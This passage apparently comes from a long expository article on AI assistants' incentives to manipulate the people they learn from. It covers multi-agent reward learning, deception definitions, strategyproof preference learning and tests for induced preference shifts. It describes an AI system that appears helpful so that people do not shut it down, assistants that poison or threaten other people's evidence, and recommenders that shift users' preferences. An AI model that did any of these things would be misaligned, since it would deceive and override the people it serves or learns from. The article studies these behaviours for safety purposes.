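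The calculation depends on both assistants using the prior, whereas Ward and colleagues state their result for a manipulator that uses it. If assistant T ignores the prior, it responds to an honest "type two" by making 90 of type two, which is worth 43.2 to team M. Adding the value of assistant M's own mixture brings the total to 93.2, slightly less than the 93.6 from the threat. If every pair of weights that satisfies the assumption is equally likely, observing and threatening tie on average.

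It's worse if only the target's assistant uses the prior. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 again, the assumption is false. After the poisoning, assistant T still hears the other person say "type one", treats this as evidence about its own silent owner, and makes 90 of type one. Poisoning now gives team M 144 instead of 122. Ward argues that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because their assistants learn more from it if it is correct. That reason applies to the potential manipulator's designer, but the potential target's designer has to weigh better learning against greater exposure to manipulation. The forum post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* treats the choice of priors as a general obstacle when several parties deploy separate agents and hope for an outcome that all of them accept.

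### How quickly honest behaviour loses its value

The remedy works only while observing a person is worth more than corrupting them. A simple model gives an idea of how long that lasts. Suppose everyone has an identical reward, described by one number, and the assistant starts with a prior variance of 1. Each honest person provides an independent estimate with a noise variance of 1. With squared-error loss, the assistant's expected loss is its remaining variance, which is 1/(n + 1) after n people. The nth person is therefore worth

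1/n − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n(n + 1)).

| Person observed | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining variance | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Value of observing them | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 | 1/30 |

Suppose corrupting a person is worth 0.04 on the same scale. The fourth person is worth 0.05 as a source of evidence and the fifth about 0.033, so the assistant observes four people and corrupts the fifth. In a building of ten, it would also corrupt the remaining five. With this prior, it would leave all ten uncorrupted only if corrupting a person were worth less than 1/110, or about 0.009. In a population of 1,000, the limit would be about one millionth.

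The remedy also works best when the rewards are identical. Suppose each neighbour's reward differs from the owner's by a random amount with a variance of 4. After observing its owner, the assistant gains 0.045 from observing the first neighbour and would gain 0.038 from the second, so it stops after the first.

An assistant can have a reason to corrupt people even if everyone's reward is the same, because people with the same kind of wish can still be rivals. If all ten residents want their own parcels first, each is good evidence about the others, but each assistant still gains if the robot next door learns that that robot's owner is in no hurry. The shared value prior makes people informative about one another but doesn't give them a common interest. Ward acknowledges that influencing someone may be worth more than observing them.

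### Objections and replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's post, called the prior a temporary solution at best, because an assistant would eventually learn all it could about its reward and then start to manipulate. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed that both were problems and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the prior. He still thought it was the right type of solution, an assumption about the training environment that encourages cooperation. He suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for example by modelling people as unsure of their own preferences or as having preferences that change over time.

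Changing preferences do help in the model above. Suppose the shared reward drifts at random, adding 0.05 to the assistant's variance each day, and the assistant observes one person a day. Its variance settles at a level where each observation removes the 0.05 added that day. Observing that person stays better than corrupting them for as long as the drift continues. But a second observation on the same day is worth only 0.033, so the assistant can do without observing the other nine residents.

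Another commenter on *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* had raised this problem: once an assistant has observed enough honest people, it loses little by corrupting what it learns from the rest. Ward replied that he hadn't considered this, and added that many potential manipulators face a social dilemma, because one of them can spoil the evidence for all. In the example, suppose ten assistants have each observed the same four people. The one that corrupts the fifth gains 0.04 and loses 0.033 worth of evidence, a net gain of 0.007, while the other nine lose 0.3 in total. Each assistant ignores the others' losses when deciding what to do, so somebody would have to protect the demonstrators for all the learners, perhaps with a rule against contacting other assistants' owners.

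Ward lists two further weaknesses. A manipulative act can be informative, since a person's response to a threat can reveal what they want. In the vaccine game, for example, a target with no use for type one would lose nothing by refusing. The prior could also lead an assistant to treat the target as an "information pump" and interrogate her for everything she knows, in which case it would have a reason to keep her honest but not to treat her well.

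In the discussion, one commenter pointed out that defining manipulation as affecting a person's brain would rule out practically all communication. Ward's requirement that the target ends up worse off avoids this problem between two people, but the commenter thought it still classified almost all communication with groups as manipulation, because nearly any message makes somebody worse off. Suppose an assistant truthfully announces that the lift is out of order, and one of the ten residents takes the stairs and trips. If the assistant benefits from people avoiding the lift, the definition could count the announcement as manipulation of that resident. Judging the expected effect at the time would remove some of these cases, but not honest information that predictably helps nine residents and hurts one.

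### When behaviour reveals nothing

Interference also affects anyone else who learns from the same people. Ward proves how bad this can get in a theorem with two conditions, where m(T) denotes the policy that observers see target T follow.

1. The manipulator can manipulate the target arbitrarily, so that m(T) can be any policy.
2. The manipulator is indifferent about which target follows which policy, so that m(T) stays the same if the target changes.

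Under these conditions, nobody can learn anything about the target's reward function from her observed policy. By the first condition, observers see m(T), and by the second, m(T) would be the same if her reward function were different. Honest behaviour, by contrast, rules out some reward functions.

The second condition matters because without it, as Ward states in a corollary, behaviour can be informative to someone who knows the mapping m. For example, if a manipulator silences only people who want type two, perhaps because the others already say what it wants to hear, an observer who knows this can infer from a person's silence that she wants type two.

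He also remarks that the problem can arise without any manipulation, as long as the observer doesn't know whether manipulation has occurred. That seems too strong if the observer can assign a probability to manipulation. Suppose a resident is equally likely to want fast or quiet delivery, and there is a 50% chance that someone has forced them to say "fast". If they say "quiet", the observer can be certain that they mean it. If they say "fast", the probability that they want fast delivery rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the answer is still evidence, though weaker than an answer known to be honest.

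A limit on how many people a manipulator can reach helps too. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study records of several agents' preferences in which an adversary may have changed a fraction ε arbitrarily. The rest of the records remain honest, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to the data as a whole. In the building, a manipulator that can reach only one resident can turn a 7–3 majority into 6–4 but can't reverse it. To rely on this limit, an operator needs a reason to believe it holds.

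### Deception and intention

Ward's later work tries to define the terms that caused trouble in the discussion. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception by its effect on behaviour, without referring to beliefs. One agent has an incentive to signal a fact to another if it has an incentive to influence the other agent's decision and would lose that incentive if the other agent could observe the fact directly. It has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the other agent acts differently than it would if it observed the fact.

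They illustrate this with an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences. The system gains 10 points if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down, but gains or loses only 1 by helping. The human will shut down a system that doesn't help, so both kinds help and stay on. A human who could tell which kind it was would shut down the unaligned one, so the system has an incentive to deceive.

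The definition also covers an agent that blocks information it doesn't have itself. The poisoning in the vaccine game fits this description, because assistant M doesn't know the target's weight but stops assistant T from learning it. If assistant T could see the weight directly, the poisoning would be pointless, and assistant T would make a different batch. By this test, the poisoning deceives assistant T, although nobody tells it anything false.

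However, some of the theory doesn't carry over to this setting. A policy is truthful if the target acts as though it had observed the fact, whichever best responses the other players choose. In a two-player game with an incentive to signal, an incentive to deceive exists exactly when the policy isn't truthful. In games with more players, such as the four-player vaccine game, a policy may fail to be truthful in this sense and still convey the truth in the equilibrium the players reach.

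*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention with a similar comparison. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. If assistant T were certain to make the mixture anyway, assistant M would gain nothing by poisoning anyone, so M intends the change of batch. M doesn't intend the target's loss of 22 points, because guaranteeing that loss alone wouldn't make M as well off. A definition of manipulation that required intended harm would therefore exclude Ward's own example. His 2022 definition includes the example because it requires only that the target be worse off.

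### Assistants with different owners in 2025 and 2026

The theory of assistance games mostly covers one person and one assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends it to repeated interactions, but still with a single pair. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) identifies analyzing incentives among several agents as an important next step. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models several people who each delegate to an agent, and distinguishes failures of control from failures of cooperation. In these terms, the failure in the vaccine game is one of cooperation, so giving each owner better control over their own assistant wouldn't solve it.

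Companies have started to try out such arrangements. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long marketplace for employees. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers don't currently train language-model agents for strategic interaction with competing or adversarial agents. An owner might not know that their assistant was interfering with a neighbour; *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that strategic failures can arise from behaviour an agent's owner neither requested nor knew about. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where people deliberately use their agents to manipulate others, and argues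 that the two need different safeguards.

The most direct measurements are of how well an assistant protects its owner's interests. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 10,298 test and training cases in which an assistant deals with a party whose interests differ from its owner's. One set measures leakage, the share of the owner's exploitable private information that the other party can recover from a reply, weighted by severity. The other set contains manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements, and tests whether the assistant still makes the choice that the legitimate evidence supports. They then trained three small models against a fixed opponent.

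| Model | Leakage | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training | 37%, then 6% | 59%, then 71% |
| Marin-8B, before and after training | 57%, then 13% | 52%, then 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 58%, then 19% | 54%, then 66% |

The training didn't simply teach the models to lie. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, with similar rates before and after training. The gains are large, but the tests cover only part of Ward's problem. The opponent didn't learn, and the manipulative material was written in advance and targeted the assistant's evidence rather than the owner. An assistant that recognizes a fake endorsement may still believe an owner whom someone has threatened. The tests also don't measure whether an assistant would manipulate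 other people for its owner's benefit.

Loyalty of this kind may also conflict with the shared value prior. The prior deters manipulation because honest behaviour is informative, but a loyal assistant hides its owner's preferences from outsiders. In the vaccine game with weights of 0.52 and 0.48, both people gain if their preferences are known, whereas a tenant who reveals their budget in a rent negotiation pays more. If an assistant hides all of its owner's preferences, other assistants can learn less from observing that owner and so have less reason not to manipulate them. Designers would need to identify which preferences are safe to share, which is easier when the owners' interests mostly overlap.

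Stopping assistants from interfering with other people doesn't guarantee honest evidence, because an owner may gain by misleading the assistant that is supposed to learn from them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses this incentive for people whose learning agents play against one another.

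## Giving demonstrators reasons to be honest

People who share a robot have a more direct reason to mislead it than people who each have their own assistant, because the shared robot acts on the group's combined wishes. Fickinger and colleagues study this problem in multi-principal assistance games, which extend the assistance game to several people. The robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards while each person cares only about their own, so the players no longer share a payoff.

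In the version closest to IRL, each of N people gives one demonstration, and the robot acts after observing them all. Write τᵢ for person i's demonstration, τ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and g for the rule that turns demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. A strategic demonstrator chooses τᵢ to maximise the expected value of

Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)).

Here the person cares only about how the demonstration affects the robot, and not about what it is like to give.

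### Gibbard's theorem

In 1978 Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures in which several people each make a choice and the outcome depends on all the choices and possibly on chance. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone has a choice that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the rest do. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to learning from demonstrations, so a straightforward learning rule must be a lottery over "duple" and "unilateral" rules. Under a duple rule, the robot only ever does one of two things. Under a unilateral rule, one person picks from a fixed menu, whose items may themselves be lotteries.

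The delivery robot that follows the majority has only two options, fast and quiet, so its rule is a duple and nobody gains by lying. A third option can give people a reason to lie. Suppose four residents favour fast delivery, four favour quiet and two favour a compromise, and the robot chooses the option demonstrated most often, breaking ties at random. If the last two prefer quiet to fast, they gain by demonstrating quiet, which then wins 6 to 4 instead of tying with fast.

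Borda count has the same weakness. In the earlier example with five people, red beat blue by 7 points to 6, although three of the five put blue first. If two of those three claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. Since ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, people who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, in which the operator must choose incentives and sampling methods as well as a rule for combining the answers.

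### The best lie against feature matching

A robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and matches the average feature counts is easy to manipulate. Suppose nine residents demonstrate a count of 2 for some feature, and the tenth wants the robot to have a count of 4. If the tenth is honest, the mean is (9 × 2 + 4)/10 = 2.2. To raise the mean to 4, the tenth would have to demonstrate a count of 10 × 4 − 18 = 22. If the highest possible count is 10, the tenth can raise the mean only to 2.8, by demonstrating 10. If the robot matched the median instead, its target would stay at 2 whatever the tenth resident demonstrated.

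With several features, Fickinger and colleagues have the strategic person choose the demonstration whose feature counts are as close as possible to

N F(πᵢ) − Σ F(τⱼ),

where F(πᵢ) is the feature counts of the policy the person wants the robot to follow, and the sum runs over the other people's demonstrations. This is a least-squares problem. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Feature counts are weighted sums of these probabilities, and the rules of the environment put only linear constraints on them, so a standard solver finds the answer in polynomial time. Some voting rules get protection from the difficulty of computing a good lie, but feature matching doesn't.

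The result is not always the best possible lie, because squared distance treats all features alike and the person may care far more about one than another. The calculation also requires knowing what everyone else will demonstrate. But a resident who wants more of one feature doesn't need that information, because demonstrating more of it always helps as long as the mean stays below their target.

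The other nine may distort their demonstrations too. If they still want a mean of 2 while the tenth demonstrates 10, they can get it by each cutting their count to about 1.1. At that point nobody can gain by changing their demonstration. The robot behaves as it would have under the median, but all ten demonstrations are false, and an operator who reused them for another purpose would learn the wrong thing about everyone.

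In an earlier 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues ran a similar calculation on a five-by-six grid with three features. The strategic person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was this person's best option when the other person cared only about the first feature, but the solver found a dishonest one that did better when the other person cared only about the third. People have less reason to lie when they already agree about much of what the robot should do.

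Estimating each person's reward separately doesn't solve the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with deliveries. Fast delivery scores 3 on speed and 0 on quiet, while a compromise scores 2 on both. One resident cares only about speed and another only about quiet, each with a weight of 1. The compromise gives them a total reward of 4 and fast delivery gives 3, so a robot that maximises the total chooses the compromise. If the first resident pretends to dislike quiet, with a weight of −1, the two reported weights on quiet cancel out. The robot then delivers fast, and the first resident gets 3 instead of 2 while the second gets 0 instead of 2.

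A similar lie works if the robot maximises the reward of the worst-off person, because people can then gain by appearing badly off. Suppose the second resident now gives speed and quiet a weight of 1/2 each. If both residents report honestly, each gets 2 from the compromise, so the robot chooses it. If the first resident claims to dislike quiet, they appear to get nothing from the compromise, and the robot again delivers fast.

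Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make a sum-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad, using a construction like the following. Suppose nine residents each have a weight of 1 on speed, and fast delivery scores 10 on it. The tenth cares only about chatting with the robot, and a slow delivery offers a chat worth 0.1 to them. The slow robot also has a blue light that scores 10.1 on brightness, which nobody cares about. If the method allows weights of up to 9, the tenth can claim a weight of 9 on brightness. Slow delivery then has a reported total of at least 90.9, against 90 for fast. The robot therefore chooses slow delivery, and the true total falls from 90 to 0.1.

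### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, to illustrate the problem. Tay was designed to learn from its conversations, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. It learned from people who knew they were training it, rather than from recordings of ordinary conversations. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, its users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted something different from the other users. The pranksters got their way by sending extreme messages, and many of them.

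Extreme messages are like the tenth resident's count of 10, and a median over people would limit their effect. Counting each person once would deal with the large number of messages, unless the pranksters opened more accounts. Fickinger and colleagues instead argue that the problem wouldn't have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where posting racist comments has consequences.

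That seems right for racist comments, but this penalty applies to anything colleagues disapprove of, sincere or not. If residents had to make their delivery requests in front of their neighbours, someone with an honest but unpopular wish might hide it. A better penalty would apply only to people whose demonstrations differ from what they want.

### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

Fickinger and colleagues get such a cost by having people demonstrate with real consequences for themselves. For example, the operator could let each resident choose their own deliveries for a month before the robot settles on one policy for the building. A resident who pretends to want something else has to live with it for that month. In the model, person i now chooses a demonstration to maximise the expected value of

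β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)),

where β is the importance of the demonstration's direct consequences relative to the robot's later behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues call a learning rule "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own actions.

A small β can be enough to keep demonstrators honest. Suppose the resident who wants a count of 4 loses 1 point for every unit by which a count differs from 4, both in their own demonstration and in the robot's behaviour. If they exaggerate by one unit, they lose β points on their demonstration and move the mean of ten demonstrations by 0.1, so they are honest if β is above 0.1. In a group of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.001, because each person has less influence on the mean.

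β must be much larger to guarantee honesty under every learning rule, because some rules let a single demonstration decide everything. Fickinger and colleagues state that if all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every rule is straightforward when β > M. This is easy to see when the demonstration and the robot's behaviour each last one step. Demonstrating anything but a favourite action loses at least 1 unit of reward, which lowers the person's total by at least β, and they can gain at most M from the robot. Someone with two equal favourites may still choose between them strategically, so the bound only ensures that everyone demonstrates one of their favourites.

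The bound doesn't hold for longer tasks, because M limits the reward for a single step, while the gain from a lie can build up over many steps. Suppose four residents each demonstrate ten deliveries. The robot then makes ten deliveries of whichever kind it saw most often, breaking ties at random. One resident values a fast delivery at 2, a compromise at 1 and a quiet delivery at 0, so M = 2, and we can set β = 3. The other three have demonstrated a total of 15 compromises and 15 quiet deliveries. If the first resident demonstrates ten fast deliveries, compromises and quiet deliveries tie, and the robot's ten deliveries are worth 5 to that resident on average. If the resident replaces one fast delivery with a compromise, they lose 3 on the demonstration, but compromises become the most common kind and the robot's deliveries are worth 10. The resident gains by lying even though β is greater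 than M. For a task with T steps and deterministic outcomes, it is enough that β > TM, where TM is 20 in this example.

For one-step rewards that aren't whole numbers, Fickinger and colleagues give the bound β > M/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best reward. With M = 1 and a gap of 0.1, β has to be above 10. People who are nearly indifferent between their top two options determine the threshold, because they lose almost no reward by demonstrating their second choice instead of their first.

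Fickinger and colleagues also simulated a gridworld with one honest and one strategic person. The strategic person became honest once β passed about 100, and the total reward from the robot's behaviour then rose significantly. This threshold isn't comparable with the bounds above, because β in the simulation set the trade-off between the demonstration's reward and the squared distance from the target feature counts, so it depends on the scale of the features.

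### How many demonstrations are enough

The earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues shows how an operator can discourage lying by collecting more demonstrations. In its "bandit apprentice" model, each person repeatedly chooses from the same options and receives the reward each time. The robot watches and then acts once. If someone's favourite option is worth 1 and their next-best is worth 0.75, each insincere choice loses them at least 0.25, while influencing the robot gains them at most 1. Someone who makes more than four insincere choices is therefore always worse off than if they had been honest, however many choices they make in total.

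A person might still gain from up to four lies if the learning rule is sensitive to small changes. Fickinger and colleagues deal with this by having the robot count only each person's most frequent choice as their vote. To change that vote, a person would have to lie in at least half of their demonstrations. In this example, honesty is the best strategy once each person gives more than eight demonstrations, and the robot can still choose among more than two options without letting one person dictate the result.

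Most robots act many more times than they watch, which weakens this remedy. If the robot in the example makes 1,000 deliveries after the demonstrations, changing its behaviour could be worth up to 1,000 to someone. The operator would then need more than 8,000 demonstrations from each person, and the robot would spend most of its working life watching. The remedy therefore suits robots that mainly assist people who keep doing the task themselves. It would work less well in a building where residents demonstrate for one month and the robot then acts on what it learned for years.

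Even a modest loss to the liar can reduce lying, though. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. A person can gain by lying only when one of the others votes for that person's second choice and the other votes for the third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. The table shows two people in this position, first when they only announce a vote, and then when they also receive what they vote for, with β = 1.

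| Utilities | Announcing: honest | Announcing: lie | Demonstrating: honest | Demonstrating: lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The first person would lie only when announcing a vote, while the second would also lie when demonstrating one. Across all possible utilities, one third of cases are manipulable when people announce their votes, and one ninth when they demonstrate them. The earlier paper gives the reduction as one ninth, but a direct calculation supports the later version, in which the reduction is two ninths. These shares don't predict how often people would lie, which also depends on what they expect others to do.

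### Learning more than favourites

Making demonstrations matter gives people a reason to demonstrate their favourites, but not to show accurately how strongly they prefer them. A resident who slightly prefers fast delivery can choose it every time. They lose nothing by doing so, because they like it best, and a robot that uses the noisily rational model will infer that the preference is very strong. So even a large β doesn't prevent the kind of exaggeration that matters most to a robot that maximises the sum of rewards.

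To learn more than people's top choices, Fickinger and colleagues propose a collaborative mechanism. People take turns choosing an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Everyone prefers to receive good rewards early, so they choose their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on, which reveals their full ranking. An option gets 1 point from each person who chooses it in the first round, 1/2 point in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The robot has a 50% chance of stopping at some point and picking an option at random. Otherwise, it picks each option with a probability proportional to its points.

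Fickinger and colleagues prove that the mechanism's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best total reward to the expected total reward, is O(√(M log M)), where M now stands for the number of options. This bound doesn't depend on how many people take part, and it grows by a factor of about 4.5 when the number of options goes from 10 to 100. The earlier paper uses another convention to put people on a common scale, assuming that each person's rewards add up to 1.

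The robot gets honest rankings this way, but it often makes poor choices. Even if everyone agrees on the best of three options, the mechanism selects it only 44% of the time. The mechanism also still fits Gibbard's theorem, which allows lotteries over unilateral rules. Picking options in proportion to their points is the same as drawing one person at random and then using a fixed lottery over that person's ranking, with the best odds for their first choice.

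### What honesty costs in performance

Kleine Buening and colleagues ask how much performance any learning method must give up to keep people honest. They study robots that learn from k people's pairwise comparisons, and call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. They conclude that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward.

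The loss arises when, for example, ten residents each have a private favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared option is worth 9.9 in total. A robot that follows a randomly chosen resident's first choice is strategyproof, but the result is worth only 1 in total. Always choosing between the same two options would also be strategyproof, but if there are many options, those two are unlikely to include the shared one.

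The proof doesn't cover some randomized strategyproof methods. The robot could pick a resident at random, then toss a coin between their first and second choices. Nobody would gain by lying about their ranking, and the expected total in this example would be about 5.4, more than half of the best possible. But this rule would never choose the shared option if it came third on everyone's list. No fixed lottery can give every place on a long list a high probability, so the 1/k limit still seems right when there are enough options.

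To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the robot can set each feature independently of the others, so it can always move faster without making more noise. Their method estimates each person's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians compatible with the data. If the weights were known exactly, the robot would turn each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Exaggerating a positive weight would then have no effect, and pretending that it is negative could only make the result worse for the person doing it.

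Without that assumption, people can manipulate the median too. Suppose again that fast delivery scores 3 on speed and 0 on quiet, and the compromise scores 2 on both. Three residents have these weights.

| Resident | Weight on speed | Weight on quiet | Value of fast | Value of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 24 | 28 |
| Third | 20 | 11 | 60 | 62 |
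| Median weights | 8 | 6 | 24 | 28 |

The robot chooses the compromise, which two of the three residents prefer. If the first resident claims a weight of 30 on speed, the median weight on speed rises to 20. Under the median weights, fast delivery is then worth 60 and the compromise is worth 52, so the robot delivers fast. Since fast delivery is usually noisier, a delivery operator can't count on the guarantee.

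Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can change the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The gain also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the robot might do. Ordinary guarantees only need good coverage of the best policy, but a lie can lead the robot to a different policy.

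With d features, and ignoring logarithms, their bound on the loss in average reward is proportional to

√(d/k) + c k √(d/n),

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using medians instead of means, and the second from estimation errors. Because k multiplies the second term, having ten times as many people requires a hundred times as many comparisons from each person to keep that term the same.

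The first term is also too optimistic for some populations. The proof assumes that the median approaches the mean as more people take part, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. If 70% of people have a weight of −1 on speed and 30% have a weight of 4, the mean is 0.5 and the median is −1, however large the population. Even with more data, the robot will then go slowly although going fast has the higher total reward.

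### Votes, lotteries and payments

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses robots that fit one noisily rational model to everyone's choices and then act with the fitted probabilities. If the choices used for training resemble those the robot will face, a demonstrator always gains by exaggerating, and always gains more by exaggerating more. For example, a resident who honestly picks fast delivery 73% of the time could pick it 95% of the time, as though they cared three times as much. In a group of ten, this makes the robot deliver fast 2.2 percentage points more often. Always picking fast would raise the gain to 2.7 points, the most the resident can achieve.

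If everyone does this, they all pick their favourite every time. The robot then acts, on average, as though it drew a resident at random for each decision and did what that resident wanted. This rule, called random dictatorship, is strategyproof, so nobody has any further reason to lie. But an operator who relies on the noise in people's choices to measure how strong their preferences are may lose that noise as soon as people learn how the robot uses it.

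Random dictatorship protects minorities better than majority voting does, but it can still lose a lot of reward. Suppose one resident gains 100 from quiet delivery and the other nine gain 1 each from fast delivery. Choosing quiet gives a total of 100. Random dictatorship chooses quiet 10% of the time, for an expected total of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1, while a majority vote chooses fast and gives 9. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that the worst-case loss has no limit. However, when the researchers applied random dictatorship to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, it lost only a limited share of the best total. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. The researchers assumed the recorded choices were honest, so the results measure how much reward the rule would lose, not whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

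Another strategyproof option is to hold a separate vote on each decision that has two alternatives. A resident's vote on morning deliveries affects only morning deliveries, so they have no reason to misrepresent their preference. But they can't trade influence over mornings, which they barely care about, for more influence over nights.

Payments can account for how strongly people prefer an option. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the loss their report imposes on others. Suppose the other residents together would gain 3 more from quiet delivery than from fast. A resident who would gain 5 from fast delivery can get it by saying so and paying 3. One who would gain only 2 could get it by claiming to gain 10, but would still pay 3 and lose 1 overall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods of this type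 for training language models, along with peer prediction, which sets payments for subjective answers that nobody can check directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a poor measure of utility when people have unequal wealth.

Operators can also reward honesty with future influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for rules under which workers who give feedback repeatedly gain more long-term influence or payment by being truthful than by misreporting. It also requires the average loss per round to shrink towards zero over time. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a related method by Hao and Duan identifies the most accurate person over time and adjusts everyone's weights accordingly. Like active teacher selection, such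 a method could mistake disagreement for unreliability when residents want different things.

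## Testing a trained system for influence on its teachers

A robot may influence the people it learns from even if its designers tried to remove its incentive to do so. The designers may have used a wrong model of people, or the robot may have discovered, by trial and error during training, an unforeseen way to influence the evidence it learns from. Operators therefore need to test the trained system as well as its design.

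An operator has two ways to test whether a trained robot influences the people it learns from. In a simulation, the operator knows what everyone wants and can check the robot's conclusions against it. In a real building, nobody knows the true rewards, so the operator compares two estimates of them. One comes from how people behave around the trained robot, and the other from how they behave when the robot follows a passive policy, choosing its actions without regard to what it will learn or how much reward it will get.

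### A simulated population with known rewards

The operator gives each simulated resident a reward function and a rule for turning it into behaviour. The robot then trains on these residents as it would in the building, and the operator compares the rewards it infers with the true ones. Some residents should behave in ways the robot's model doesn't account for, because a robot that assumes people are noisily rational will look too good if tested only on such people. The residents' wishes should also be able to change, or the operator can't tell whether the robot would change them.

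Suppose the residents' average weight on speed is 2.0 at the start. The table shows three ways the simulation could end.

| What the robot did | True weight at the end | Weight the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Had no influence | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Distorted the evidence | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Changed what residents want | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Comparing the last two columns exposes the robot that distorted the evidence, but not the one that changed people's wishes, because that robot's estimate is correct. To detect the change in wishes, the operator has to rerun the simulation with the same residents and a passive policy, then compare the true weights at the end of the two runs.

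Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made a comparison of this kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented simulated users' preferences as directions on a circle. These preferences drifted towards whatever the users expected to be easy to satisfy. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their preferences there. The passive policy showed random items.

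The researchers scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
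| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by giving users items that they would originally have valued at slightly below zero. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, but by less. The penalised recommender trained on all three scores, so its high values in the last two columns are unsurprising. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version.

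These results used the true rules for how preferences changed, which a real operator wouldn't know, so the researchers also trained a neural network on recorded choices to predict these changes. The network estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's last two scores at 1.28 and 2.05, although the true values were negative. Its estimates still ranked the penalised version higher overall. A learned model of users may thus be good enough for choosing between two policies and still make a harmful one look acceptable.

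The random recommender also moved users, but towards a different part of the circle. A passive policy is only a reference point, so an operator who wants to know the robot's total effect also needs a comparison group with no robot. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase the recommender's reward. It therefore demonstrates that the test can work, but not how often real recommenders shift preferences.

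### Comparing two policies in real buildings

In real buildings, the operator runs the passive policy for some residents and the trained policy for others over the same period, and applies the same IRL method to both sets of records. Suppose the estimated weight on speed is 2.0 under the passive policy and 2.6 under the trained one, each with a standard error of 0.1. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

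√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14,

so the gap of 0.6 is about 4.2 standard errors. If the policies made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 40,000 tests.

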